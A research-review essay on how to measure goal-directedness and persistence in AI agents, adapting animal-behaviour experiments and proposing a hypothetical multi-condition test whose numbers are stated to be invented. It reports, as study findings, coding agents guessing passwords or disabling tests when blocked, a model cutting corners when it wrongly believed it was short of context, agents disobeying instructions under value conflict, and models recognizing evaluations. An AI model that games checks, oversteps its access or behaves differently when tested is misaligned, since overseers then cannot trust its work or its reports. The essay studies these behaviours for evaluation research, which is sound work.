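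The experimenter must also define the goal separately from the behavior. An agent that opens the same file sixty times perfectly fits the goal of opening that file. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the candidate goals can refer to an agent's own actions, every agent that acts consistently gets the maximum score on their measure. The measure avoids this problem when the goal concerns effects on the world, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese.

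### Moves through a maze

Arghal and colleagues compared a language model's choices with a goal by having GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move one square at a time toward a marked square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to explore, and a standard algorithm could find the best moves from any position. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. A run ended once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, which cut off runs where the model was moving back and forth.

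The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open spaces to 67% in mazes. The model had the same instructions throughout, so the decline probably reflects harder tasks rather than a weaker goal. This is why Everitt and colleagues measure ability separately.

Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and goal squares. These changes leave the task equally difficult, and none of them significantly affected the model's performance across 300 pairs of grids. However, this comparison could miss a habit such as moving right, which might help an agent on one grid and hurt it on the mirror image. If the goal lay to the left as often as to the right in the original grids, these gains and losses would cancel out across the pairs. Measuring the size of the difference within each pair would be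 a better test.

### A key that opens nothing

A distractor is something that may attract an agent but doesn't help it reach its goal. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the path, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key a distractor. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

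An action count would show only that some runs were longer than necessary, while the distractor helps show where the extra moves went. A restless agent should scatter its unnecessary moves, but one drawn to the key should make most of them toward it.

In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Because the paths were the same length, counting actions could not have revealed a preference between them.

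These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what would happen by chance. In the grids without a door, only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so the 75% is based on few moves. In an open area, about half of the possible moves bring an agent closer to any given object. The 67% would also be more informative alongside the share of runs that took the same path when there was no key on it.

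Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress, as in many games. The instructions could also explain its attraction to keys, since they describe how keys and doors work and include the line "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". A model that fetches a useless key may be misapplying this instruction rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

### Wrong belief or weak pursuit

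A model may make a bad move because it has misread the grid, or because it understands the grid but isn't closely pursuing the goal. Since the move looks the same either way, Arghal and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers what each square contained. The predictions formed a map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it.

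The map was right for about 70% of squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal within an average of two squares of their true positions. Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this map. If a move was wrong on the real grid but right on the map, the model may have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken belief about where things were. On average across grid types, 58% of the wrong moves fit this pattern. Arghal and colleagues conclude that imperfect beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness.

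The 58% probably overstates how many errors came from false beliefs. Some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did (87% versus 82.5% on average). If the map had captured the model's beliefs accurately and the model had acted on them, the map should have predicted its moves at least as well. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to one exact position each for the agent and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

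A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run where the agent or goal was in a different place. This changed none of 456 actions when they did it in one layer at a time, but always changed the action when they did it in every layer, so the relevant information may be spread across the layers.

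In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model's internal representation of a goal can affect what it does. They gave a Qwen coding model programming tasks of two to four steps and identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They could usually extract a correct description of the next step from these heads' output before the model began writing that step. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing a program in a different language, it usually wrote code for the same step in that language. The heads therefore seem to represent what to do rather than which words to write.

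This representation lasted while the model wrote the code for a step. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with its progress, rather than carrying an unchanged goal forward. But models of this size did not reliably stick to a step when they met an obstacle, so representing a goal internally doesn't guarantee persistence.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

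An agent's choices may fit its goal at first but not later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They had agents manage a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. To pressure the agents, they used emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no direct instruction to switch. The main drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that an agent invests in stocks that fit its goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. An agent can't improve this score just by trading more often.

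When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, the four models drifted substantially, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift. But an agent can also resist pressure by repeating its first decisions out of habit, so resistance doesn't necessarily show commitment to a goal.

A harder test required the agents to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always returned to buying the right stocks, even after 64 simulated quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the most difficult version, which combined the temporary switch in goals with outside pressure, it kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

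Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks from the temporary phase than by buying more of them. Counting their trades wouldn't show this problem, because it consists of trades they didn't make.

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced their earlier messages and tool calls with random text. The agents drifted more when there was more of this text, which suggests that they tend to continue patterns in their own history. A similar length of one repeated token had much less effect, so length alone probably didn't cause the drift. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because most of the correlations that support it were not statistically significant.

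Newer models resist direct pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models from 2025. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in all the stock-trading tests. Some models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

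Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini consistently recovered under pressure only when it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. Recovery also depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents decide the order in which emergency-room patients would see a doctor, most models recovered from inherited drift.

Drift can also show that an agent has a competing goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favored one value and code comments that supported another. In one experiment, they instructed GPT-5 mini to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check, while the comments supported keeping it. By the ninth of twelve tasks, the agent was disobeying the instructions in every run. It showed little drift when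 the instructions favored security and the comments favored speed.

GPT-5 mini drifted in only one direction, which suggests that it was increasingly acting on a preference for security. An agent that was just losing track of its instructions should drift in both directions. The preference differs between models, since Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes abandoned an instruction to protect privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

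### What behavior leaves undecided

Even a complete record of an agent's past choices may not reveal what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an ideal case in which the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, and observers know its goal but can't see its internal model of how the world works.

Suppose a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B and knows how well each works in ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The equations that Bellot and colleagues give for two possible internal models imply these success rates:

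| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the AI has experienced, but they lead to different choices for the new patients. An observer who expected treatment B and saw the AI choose A might wrongly conclude that it no longer cared about the patients' health.

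In this example, observers can rule out treatment A for the new patients only if

P(that blood pressure and success, given B) + P(that blood pressure and failure, given A) > 1

Only 40% of ordinary patients have that blood pressure, so the sum can't exceed 0.8. No record of ordinary patients could settle the question unless that blood pressure were more common among them. Bellot and colleagues show that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the possibilities. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any choice.

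These limits apply to predictions about untested situations. To find out what an agent does when the software fault is already fixed, an experimenter can create that situation and watch. The result still may not predict what the agent does in other situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, for example, a mouse looking for cheese may look the same as one wandering at random. MEG gives both mice a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that an agent may be goal-directed even when there is no evidence of it. Experimenters can reduce this problem by using tasks in which the goal clearly favors some choices over others.

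Another objection is that the same behavior can fit many goals. A mouse that approaches cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by replacing the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but finer distinctions will always remain. A test that distinguishes goal pursuit from general activity doesn't have to settle all of them, because a mouse that only tends to keep moving should go away from the cheese about as often as toward it, whichever of these goals is being tested.

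Behavior is harder to interpret when other agents are present. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be trying to mislead a rival. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that accounting for such strategies quickly becomes computationally impractical. Testing one agent alone avoids this problem, but the results may be less informative about how it behaves around others.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't identify a network's task from its weights. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the classifier didn't use their activations. Sen Sharma and colleagues did find readable representations of sub-goals in a language model, although their prompts had stated those sub-goals.

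*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can describe almost any system as having a goal. Someone could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure makes this interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goal. The paper adds that a high score shows only that the goal describes the behavior well, not that it is the agent's own goal.

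Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings. Naming the goal before the test also makes it possible for a system to fail. If the goal is to keep a room at the temperature its owner chooses, the broken thermostat fails as soon as the owner chooses 18°C.

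## What does not carry over from animals to AI agents

An experimenter can name a goal in advance for a rat, a thermostat or an AI agent, but the animal experiments also rely on facts about animals. Pressing a lever tires a rat, food matters to it when it is hungry, and it can stop whenever it likes. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, 2025) warns that tests designed for people may lead researchers to credit AI systems with abilities they lack, or to miss abilities they have, and recommends learning from research on animals, which has long dealt with unfamiliar subjects. But some of the assumptions behind tests designed for rats do not hold for AI agents.

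### Who pays for the work

A breakpoint is informative because each press takes physical effort. When Rivera and colleagues let rats reset the work requirement, the rats accepted a delay to avoid more presses. An AI agent's tool calls cost its operator money, but they take no physical effort from the agent.

Training may not supply a cost either. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes what training maximizes with the formula

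J = E[R] − λE[T]

Here R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the length of the reasoning, λ is the penalty per unit of length, and E stands for an average. The usual training methods for reasoning models set λ to zero, so longer reasoning carries no penalty. Anything that discourages it has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty that developers add or the context window, which limits how much text a model can read at once.

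Pressing a lever tires a rat whether or not food arrives, but a length penalty can almost vanish when a model is likely to fail. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version, in which a correct answer of l tokens earns 1 − γl and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the model has a chance p of answering correctly, its average reward is p(1 − γl), so each extra token lowers that average by γp. If γ is 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens lower it by 0.09 when success is 90% likely, but by only 0.005 when success is 5% likely. A model trained this way might therefore write the most on hopeless tasks, which an experimenter could mistake for persistence.

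Some models seem to have a trained preference for using less text, but nobody knows how strong it is. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let agents choose when to compact their context (shorten the record of their earlier work). When the instructions suggested waiting until the available space was 85% full, Kimi first compacted at a median of about 84%. Without that instruction, the median was 29%. DeepSeek's median fell from 83% to 40%. The paper attributes this to developers training many models to keep their context short. If this preference deters agents from using text as effort deters animals from pressing a lever, it differs in that a single instruction can largely override it.

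Models also don't reliably save effort when they could. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared reasoning-effort settings on tasks that a model solved at every setting, and the higher settings still cost much more. Turning reasoning off still left a cost, because the agent then took more steps. An experimenter who counts only reasoning tokens, or only tool calls, may mistake a shift from one to the other for a change in effort.

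Models may even generate claims of tiredness. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The agents could take the single marshmallow at any of 20 steps. Of those that took it in the last six steps, 19.7% gave reasons in their output such as exhaustion, boredom or accumulated effort, although waiting only required writing "I wait". Bogdanov and colleagues think the models had most likely learned how people talk about self-control.

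Experimenters can give an agent a reason to make fewer tool calls by setting a shared limit on calls or deducting from its score, as in the repair examples. They could also measure an agent's existing preference for less work by adapting the rats' reset lever. Tool calls would not lower the agent's score, but it could give up some of its points to skip part of a job. An agent whose only goal was points should refuse. The most points an agent would give up estimates how strongly it prefers a shorter run, at least under those instructions.

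### A reward in a prompt is also an instruction

An experimenter can change how much a rat values food by feeding it, without giving it any instruction. But an agent told that a repair is worth 1,000 points instead of 100 may read the larger number as a request for more effort. The experimenter could then mistake obedience for sensitivity to value.

Changing the wording of a prompt is the easiest substitute for changing an animal's hunger, but the results are hard to interpret. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents that they craved marshmallows. At any given step, the odds that these agents would take the marshmallow were about four times as high as for agents without that instruction, which resembles an effect of hunger. But telling an agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds by 8.65. Agents in the role of a child mostly explained their choice by impulse, and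 those in the role of an older person mostly by costs and benefits, so they may have been acting out their parts.

Irrelevant changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. Comparing one encouraging prompt with one neutral prompt therefore can't separate an effect of motivation from an effect of phrasing.

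An experimenter can instead change the stakes without changing the request, but the model may infer other differences from the new number. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of a model that is told a product costs $8 instead of $5 and assumes that competitors' prices have changed too. An agent might likewise infer that a 1,000-point repair is harder than a 100-point one and plan for more attempts.

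Building the stakes into the task would reduce this problem. For example, the repair might restore a tool that the agent needs for one other job in one version and for ten in another. The request would be the same in both, so the agent would have to work out for itself that the repair matters more in the second. Lin also recommends combining the change under study with irrelevant changes, such as different labels. If the agent works harder on the more useful repair regardless of the labels, phrasing is unlikely to explain the difference.

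Developers could also train two copies of a model to value the same outcome differently, then give both the same prompt so that any difference between them could not come from the instructions. However, training can also change skill, speed and habits, and it can't be undone the way feeding undoes hunger. The comparison would be more like comparing genetically altered mice with their normal littermates than comparing hungry mice with full ones. Stakes built into the task seem the best substitute for hunger, although they matter to the agent only if it has accepted the whole set of jobs as its goal.

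### Whose stopping point it is

Rats and mice usually stop before the session ends. *A History of Low-Dose Ethanol Shifts the Role of Ventral Hippocampus* used sessions of 2, 4 or 8 hours, chosen partly according to how long the mice took to reach their breakpoints. Most mice reached a breakpoint before the session ended, and the ten that did not were scored at the highest requirement they had reached.

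Limits end many more runs of AI agents. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get research software working. Each of its five models did 51 runs, which ended as follows, with the number of successes in parentheses:

| Model | Agent ended the run | Ran out of time | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 (19) | 16 (7) | 4 (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25 (20) | 17 (2) | 9 (2) |
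| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 (13) | 9 (1) | 14 (0) |
| Grok 4.20 | 32 (4) | 18 (2) | 1 (0) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45 (3) | 5 (1) | 1 (0) |

Limits ended 94 of the 255 runs, and leaving those runs out would change the ranking. Over all runs, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded slightly more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, 51% against 47%. Among runs that the agents ended themselves, DeepSeek led by 80% to 61%. Seven GPT-5.3-Codex runs met the goal but continued until they timed out.

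Leaving out whole tasks can also hide differences. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) began with 200 real requests to a scientific agent and kept the 178 that all nine models ran to completion. Several models had declined some requests, so this rule allowed a comparison on the same work. A test of stopping would need to keep the declined requests, because the models differed in whether they did the work.

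Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Bogdanov and colleagues used for their agents, counts each censored run as still going until the limit and then removes it from the calculation. At each step where d of the n agents still running choose to stop, it multiplies the estimated share still working by 1 − d/n.

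Suppose three of ten agents stop at step 20, a time limit cuts off two at step 30, two more stop at step 40, and a time limit cuts off the last three at step 50. The estimated share that would continue past step 40 is (1 − 3/10) × (1 − 2/5), or 42%. Counting the cut-off agents as having chosen to stop would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 0%.

More than 80% of the runs in the marshmallow test lasted until the 20-step limit, and no method can recover what would have happened after that. The runs therefore can't show how long a typical agent would have waited for a later reward.

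The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that the limit is unrelated to when the agent would have stopped. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, require something similar when they score predictions about unfinished runs. A fixed step limit meets their condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail, such as the one Pham and colleagues built, does not. A full context window may not meet it either, because a wordy agent fills the window in fewer steps, and wordiness may be related to when the agent would have quit. Measuring run length in tokens rather than steps reduces this problem, since the limit then falls at about the same point in every run.

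A harness can also keep an agent going by giving it no clear way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repairs that they could not complete without outside help, for example because the files were read-only. Each run was limited to 80 steps, and 98.5% of runs without a lasting obstacle finished within that limit. The blocked agents usually had enough evidence of the problem after seven or eight steps, yet 34.0% of their runs continued to the limit. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person reduced this share to 6.7%.

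The agents could already submit unfinished work and mark it as unverified. The new tool made it clearer that not completing the task was acceptable, so much of the apparent persistence depended on the interface. The effect also depended on the model, since Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and barely improved.

An agent may stop because it wrongly believes it is near a limit. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes cut corners or left work unfinished when it believed it was running out of context, even with plenty left. *Lost in Context* (2026) found that when models expressed this worry in their reasoning, they gave shorter and less accurate answers to puzzles. The paper's summary argues that the models often had the skills they needed but gave up because they misjudged how much effort the task would take, though harder puzzles might cause both the worry and the errors.

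To test whether an agent itself determines where it stops, an experimenter can repeat the task with different limits, tell the agent how much of the limit remains, and give it an explicit way to stop. If the stopping point moves when only the limit changes, the harness at least partly determines it.

### Many runs but few subjects

Thirteen mice are thirteen animals with different bodies and histories. Thirteen runs of one model on one task all come from the same trained system and differ mainly through chance. Lin warns that treating such runs as independent subjects makes false positives more likely. A standard formula shows how much the difference can matter:

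effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of runs, m is the number per model, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between models. Bogdanov and colleagues did 84,540 runs with eight models, or about 10,570 per model. If ρ were 0.1, those runs would provide only about as much information about models in general as 80 independent observations. More runs of the same eight models would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 8/ρ. Their models did differ greatly. Of the 13,780 early claims the study classified, 15 came from GPT-4o mini and 4,545 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

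The unit of sampling depends on the question. Many runs of one model on one task can show how it behaves on that task. Generalizing to similar tasks requires many tasks, which a large number of runs does not guarantee. Chen and colleagues recorded 19,371 runs, but these covered 102 repair tasks from only ten software projects. Generalizing to other models requires many models, preferably from different developers, since models from one developer often share data and training methods.

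A model name may not refer to the same subject for long. Lin points out that developers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. Experimenters should therefore record the exact version and date. They should also record the harness, because a result from one harness may not hold in another.

AI agents are easier than animals to test under more than one condition, because an agent can start each condition with no memory of the other. The methamphetamine mice had more practice by the time they got the drug. The experimenter can give the same model both versions of every task and treat the tasks, rather than the runs, as the sample.

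### Subjects that recognize the experiment

Unlike a rat, a language model may be able to infer what the experimenter hopes to find. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple probe to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using a model's internal activations. The probe scored above 0.7 for all six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognize tests of its values and often identified their exact purpose.

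Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. Another study found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Still, an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

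A model's training data may also include descriptions of the test. Lin notes that the questions from a well-known personality test appear word for word in text collected from the web, so a model's answers may come from memory. The marshmallow test and progressive-ratio schedules have decades of published results. An agent that recognizes one of them might keep working because it infers that the experimenter values persistence, or it might stop where animals stopped in published studies.

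Presenting the test as ordinary work should make the agent less likely to recognize it as a test. Comparing two versions that differ in only one goal-relevant detail should also help. If the agent is equally likely to recognize both as tests, recognition may raise or lower both results but is less likely to explain the difference between them. The detail must not give the test away, as a conspicuously useless tool might. To check for this, the experimenter could ask the model in separate runs what each version seems to be testing. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of the work it does, so the length of that reasoning is an incomplete measure of effort.

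### Following an instruction or having a goal

A hungry rat already wants food when it is put in the test box, whereas an AI agent usually works on a task because someone wrote the task in its prompt. The agent's persistence may therefore show only that it follows instructions. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, not how strongly it pursues any goal it acquired in training.

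This difference doesn't matter for many predictions. Suppose an agent is told to repair the voucher system. It checks its work, tries something else when a repair fails, and stops once valid vouchers work. An observer can predict all of this by assuming that the agent wants the vouchers to work, without claiming anything about what the agent feels or where the goal came from. Experimenters also help create a rat's goal when they restrict its food, and they still treat the rat as pursuing the food.

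An agent that only follows instructions should respond differently to a change in instructions than an agent with its own goal of making the vouchers work. If the user writes that the vouchers no longer matter, the instruction-following agent should stop, but the agent with its own goal might continue or argue for continuing. The instruction-following agent might also ignore a broken voucher system that nobody mentioned. Treating the two alike could therefore make an agent seem more predictable than it is, especially in untested situations.

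The experiment with blocked repairs shows how hard it can be to tell an agent's own goal from obedience to an order. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests after they had enough evidence that they needed help. Chen and colleagues attribute such behavior to training that rewards completing tasks. Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help reduced the share of runs with these actions from 3.89% to 0.68%. Perhaps the agents had treated completing the repair as an order, which the tool relaxed. But an agent with its own goal of completing the repair might also use the tool, because handing the problem to someone who can solve it advances the repair.

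An exit that only canceled the repair would be more informative, because an agent that wanted working software would have less reason to take it. The experimenter could also change the instruction and the state of the software separately. In one version, the user withdraws the request while the fault remains, and in another, the request stands but someone else repairs the fault. An agent that stops only in the first version is following the instruction regardless of its purpose. An agent that stops only in the second is pursuing working software even after the user withdraws the request. An agent that stops in both is pursuing the goal on the user's behalf, which is what most users want.

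## How a combined test would work

Combining several of the tests described so far could separate goal pursuit from activity, passivity and lack of ability in the same agent. The test below is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. It adapts the mouse experiment that paired many short presses with one long press. The agent's goal is to get verified results from a slow data service.

### The job and its four conditions

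Suppose an insurer has a table of addresses and needs the past rainfall at each one. The agent has 150 turns to fill in as many entries as it can. It can look up one address per turn in an old archive, or it can get a verified record from the data service, which fills in a whole district at once. The agent should stop using the service when a record takes more turns than the archive would need to fill in the same entries. It can also end the run at any time.

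The test measures waiting in turns, the points at which the model chooses its next action, because a model does not experience the time between calls. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, therefore told their agents at every step how many minutes had passed. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), 18 models often failed to account for the time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool. In the rainfall test, each "wait" action lasts one turn, so an agent has to choose it again every turn to keep waiting.

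The agent does the job under four conditions, in separate runs:

| Condition | What happens | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Record n arrives after 2n different checks, which the service lists | Records |
| Waiting | Record n takes one turn to request and 2n − 1 turns of waiting in a row, and any other call restarts the wait | Records |
| Idle | A record arrives every 15 turns whatever the agent does, and the archive is offline | Calls to a tool that can't help |
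| Cancellation | The agent works as in the checking condition until the user cancels the whole job after turn 75 | Calls after the cancellation |

The tool that can't help is a weather forecast, available in every condition. A weather service would plausibly offer one, but a forecast of tomorrow's weather can't fill in an entry about past rain.

In the checking condition, an external program counts each check only once, as in PushBench, so repeating a check does not raise the count. But an agent that simply keeps acting can still raise it by doing the listed checks one after another.

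In the waiting condition, even a call to the archive restarts the wait. Without this rule, a good agent would use the time for other work, and the tester might mistake this for restlessness. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use waiting time by giving them several tasks at once and delaying the results of their tool calls. Good agents switch to another task while they wait, but weaker ones often continue a task before the result it depends on has arrived.

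A model stuck in a loop could also look patient if it wrote "wait" over and over, so the agent has to request each record separately. A stuck model would get the first record at most, then keep writing "wait" without requesting the next one.

Calls in the idle condition carry no penalty, so a few of them are weak evidence of a problem. They are more informative when compared with the agent's behavior in the waiting condition. An agent that calls the forecast tool while idle but makes no calls when one would restart its wait can control its activity when the goal requires it.

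In the rainfall test, the user cancels the job in half of the runs. In the other half, the user leaves the request in place, but someone else fills in the table. Comparing the two helps to distinguish an agent that is obeying the user from one that is trying to get the table completed. The closest existing test to the cancellation condition is in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), where users interrupt agents during long web tasks, for example to correct an error or revise the goal.

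### Why waiting needs its own condition

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the waiting condition. It gives agents 100 tasks in simulated websites, such as watching a stock until it reaches a certain price. In 20 of the tasks, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the simulation ends.

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of these 20 tasks when it had a tool that watched the page and returned when something relevant changed. With a tool that only paused for a chosen time, it succeeded on 70%, and it sometimes reported that the event had not happened and stopped watching. Across the whole benchmark, it made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with the pausing tool and 6 with the watching tool.

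The older GPT-4o succeeded on 95% to 100% of the tasks in which nothing happened, but only 12% to 14% of those that required it to act on the website. It may have done well on the first kind partly because it often failed to finish tasks. A test that only involves waiting would therefore favor passive or incapable agents, just as a test that only involves checking favors overactive ones.

SentinelBench also doesn't penalize checking too often, except through cost. Frequent checks can even help, since GPT-5.4 reacted to events slightly faster with the pausing tool. In the rainfall test, an unnecessary call during a wait always sets the agent back.

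### Changing the value and the push to act

The tester also changes two things about the job. The first is the value of each record, which fills in 11 entries in the low-value version and 21 in the high-value version. The request is the same in both versions, and the agent can see from the table how many addresses each record covers.

The other is a general push to act. Half of the runs include the instruction "Be proactive and keep things moving," and the rest include a neutral sentence of the same length. Neither sentence mentions the data service. Earlier experiments suggest that such a push can make a model act more, since telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit code greatly increased its unneeded edits.

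Required activity may also make waiting harder. Manakina and colleagues adapted the marshmallow test for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They required some agents to use a tool for asking themselves questions and made it optional for others. At any given step, the odds of taking the marshmallow were 1.42 times as high when the tool was required. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may have drawn attention to the temptation, so extra activity may not be the cause.

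Combining two values with two instructions gives four versions of each condition, or 16 runs per job. Bogdanov and colleagues used the same kind of design with 64 combinations, keeping the prompts the same except for the factors they were studying. Testing every combination shows whether changing the instruction has the same effect when the goal matters a little as when it matters a lot.

The predicted pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that each change affects something the other leaves alone. Take a capable agent that follows the goal but becomes restless under the push, interrupting one waiting turn in ten:

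| | Low value, neutral | High value, neutral | Low value, push | High value, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from checking | 5 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Records from waiting | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Forecast calls while idle | 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

The test distinguishes a higher value from the push by counting records from waiting, which only a higher value increases, and forecast calls, which only the push increases. Both changes increase the number of records from checking, so checking alone can't distinguish them.

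Real results would probably not separate the two effects completely. Hungry mice made longer holds, but they also made a few more useless short presses, so a more valuable goal might also make an agent somewhat busier. Value should still mainly change the waiting score, and the push should mainly change the number of useless calls.

### What four agents would do

The table below gives the expected results for four kinds of agent in the high-value version with the neutral instruction:

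| | Goal-directed | Overactive | Passive | Incapable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Records from checking | 10 | 11 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Records from waiting | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Forecast calls while idle | 2 | 50 | 0 | Any number |
| Calls after cancellation | 0 | 25 | 0 | Any number |

The goal-directed agent compares each record with the archive. The tenth record takes 20 turns and fills in 21 entries, one more than the archive would in the same time. The eleventh would take 22 turns and also fill in 21 entries, one fewer than the archive. The agent therefore stops after ten records, which take 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 turns, and uses the remaining 40 turns on the archive. It fills in 210 + 40 = 250 entries.

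The overactive agent makes every check the service lists. It gets its eleventh record at turn 132 and is partway through the checks for the twelfth when the limit ends its run. It has slightly fewer entries than the goal-directed agent, at 231, but one more record. Someone who counted records or calls to the service would conclude that it was at least as determined as that agent.

Waiting separates the two agents. The goal-directed agent never interrupts a wait, so it again gets ten records in 110 turns. Suppose the overactive agent makes some unnecessary call on one waiting turn in three, such as asking whether the record is ready. If an agent keeps waiting with probability p on each turn, the average number of turns it needs to complete k waits in a row is

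(p^(−k) − 1) / (1 − p)

For the overactive agent, p is 2/3, so this equals 3 × (1.5^k − 1). Adding the turn for the request gives:

| Record | Turns without interruptions | Average turns for the overactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 113.3 |

The agent takes about 81 turns on average to get the first four records. The fifth would take another 113, so the agent will usually run out of turns first. Even a fairly modest habit of interrupting causes long delays as the waits get longer.

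In the idle condition, both agents receive ten records whatever they do. The goal-directed agent tries the forecast tool twice, finds that it doesn't help and waits. The overactive agent still makes an unnecessary call on one turn in three, or 50 calls in 150 turns. After the cancellation, the goal-directed agent ends the run, while the overactive agent makes about 25 calls in the remaining 75 turns.

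Changing the value would also distinguish these two agents in the checking condition. When a record has only 11 entries filled in, the goal-directed agent should stop after five, while the overactive agent should still continue to 11. But an agent that treats every listed check as an order would also ignore the value, so this comparison alone wouldn't identify overactivity.

The passive agent does nothing on three out of four turns when it should act. Each check therefore takes it four turns on average, and it gets only about five records from checking. It loses little in the waiting condition, because each record requires only one call. An agent that passed the ability tests but got few records in both conditions would more likely be pursuing the goal weakly.

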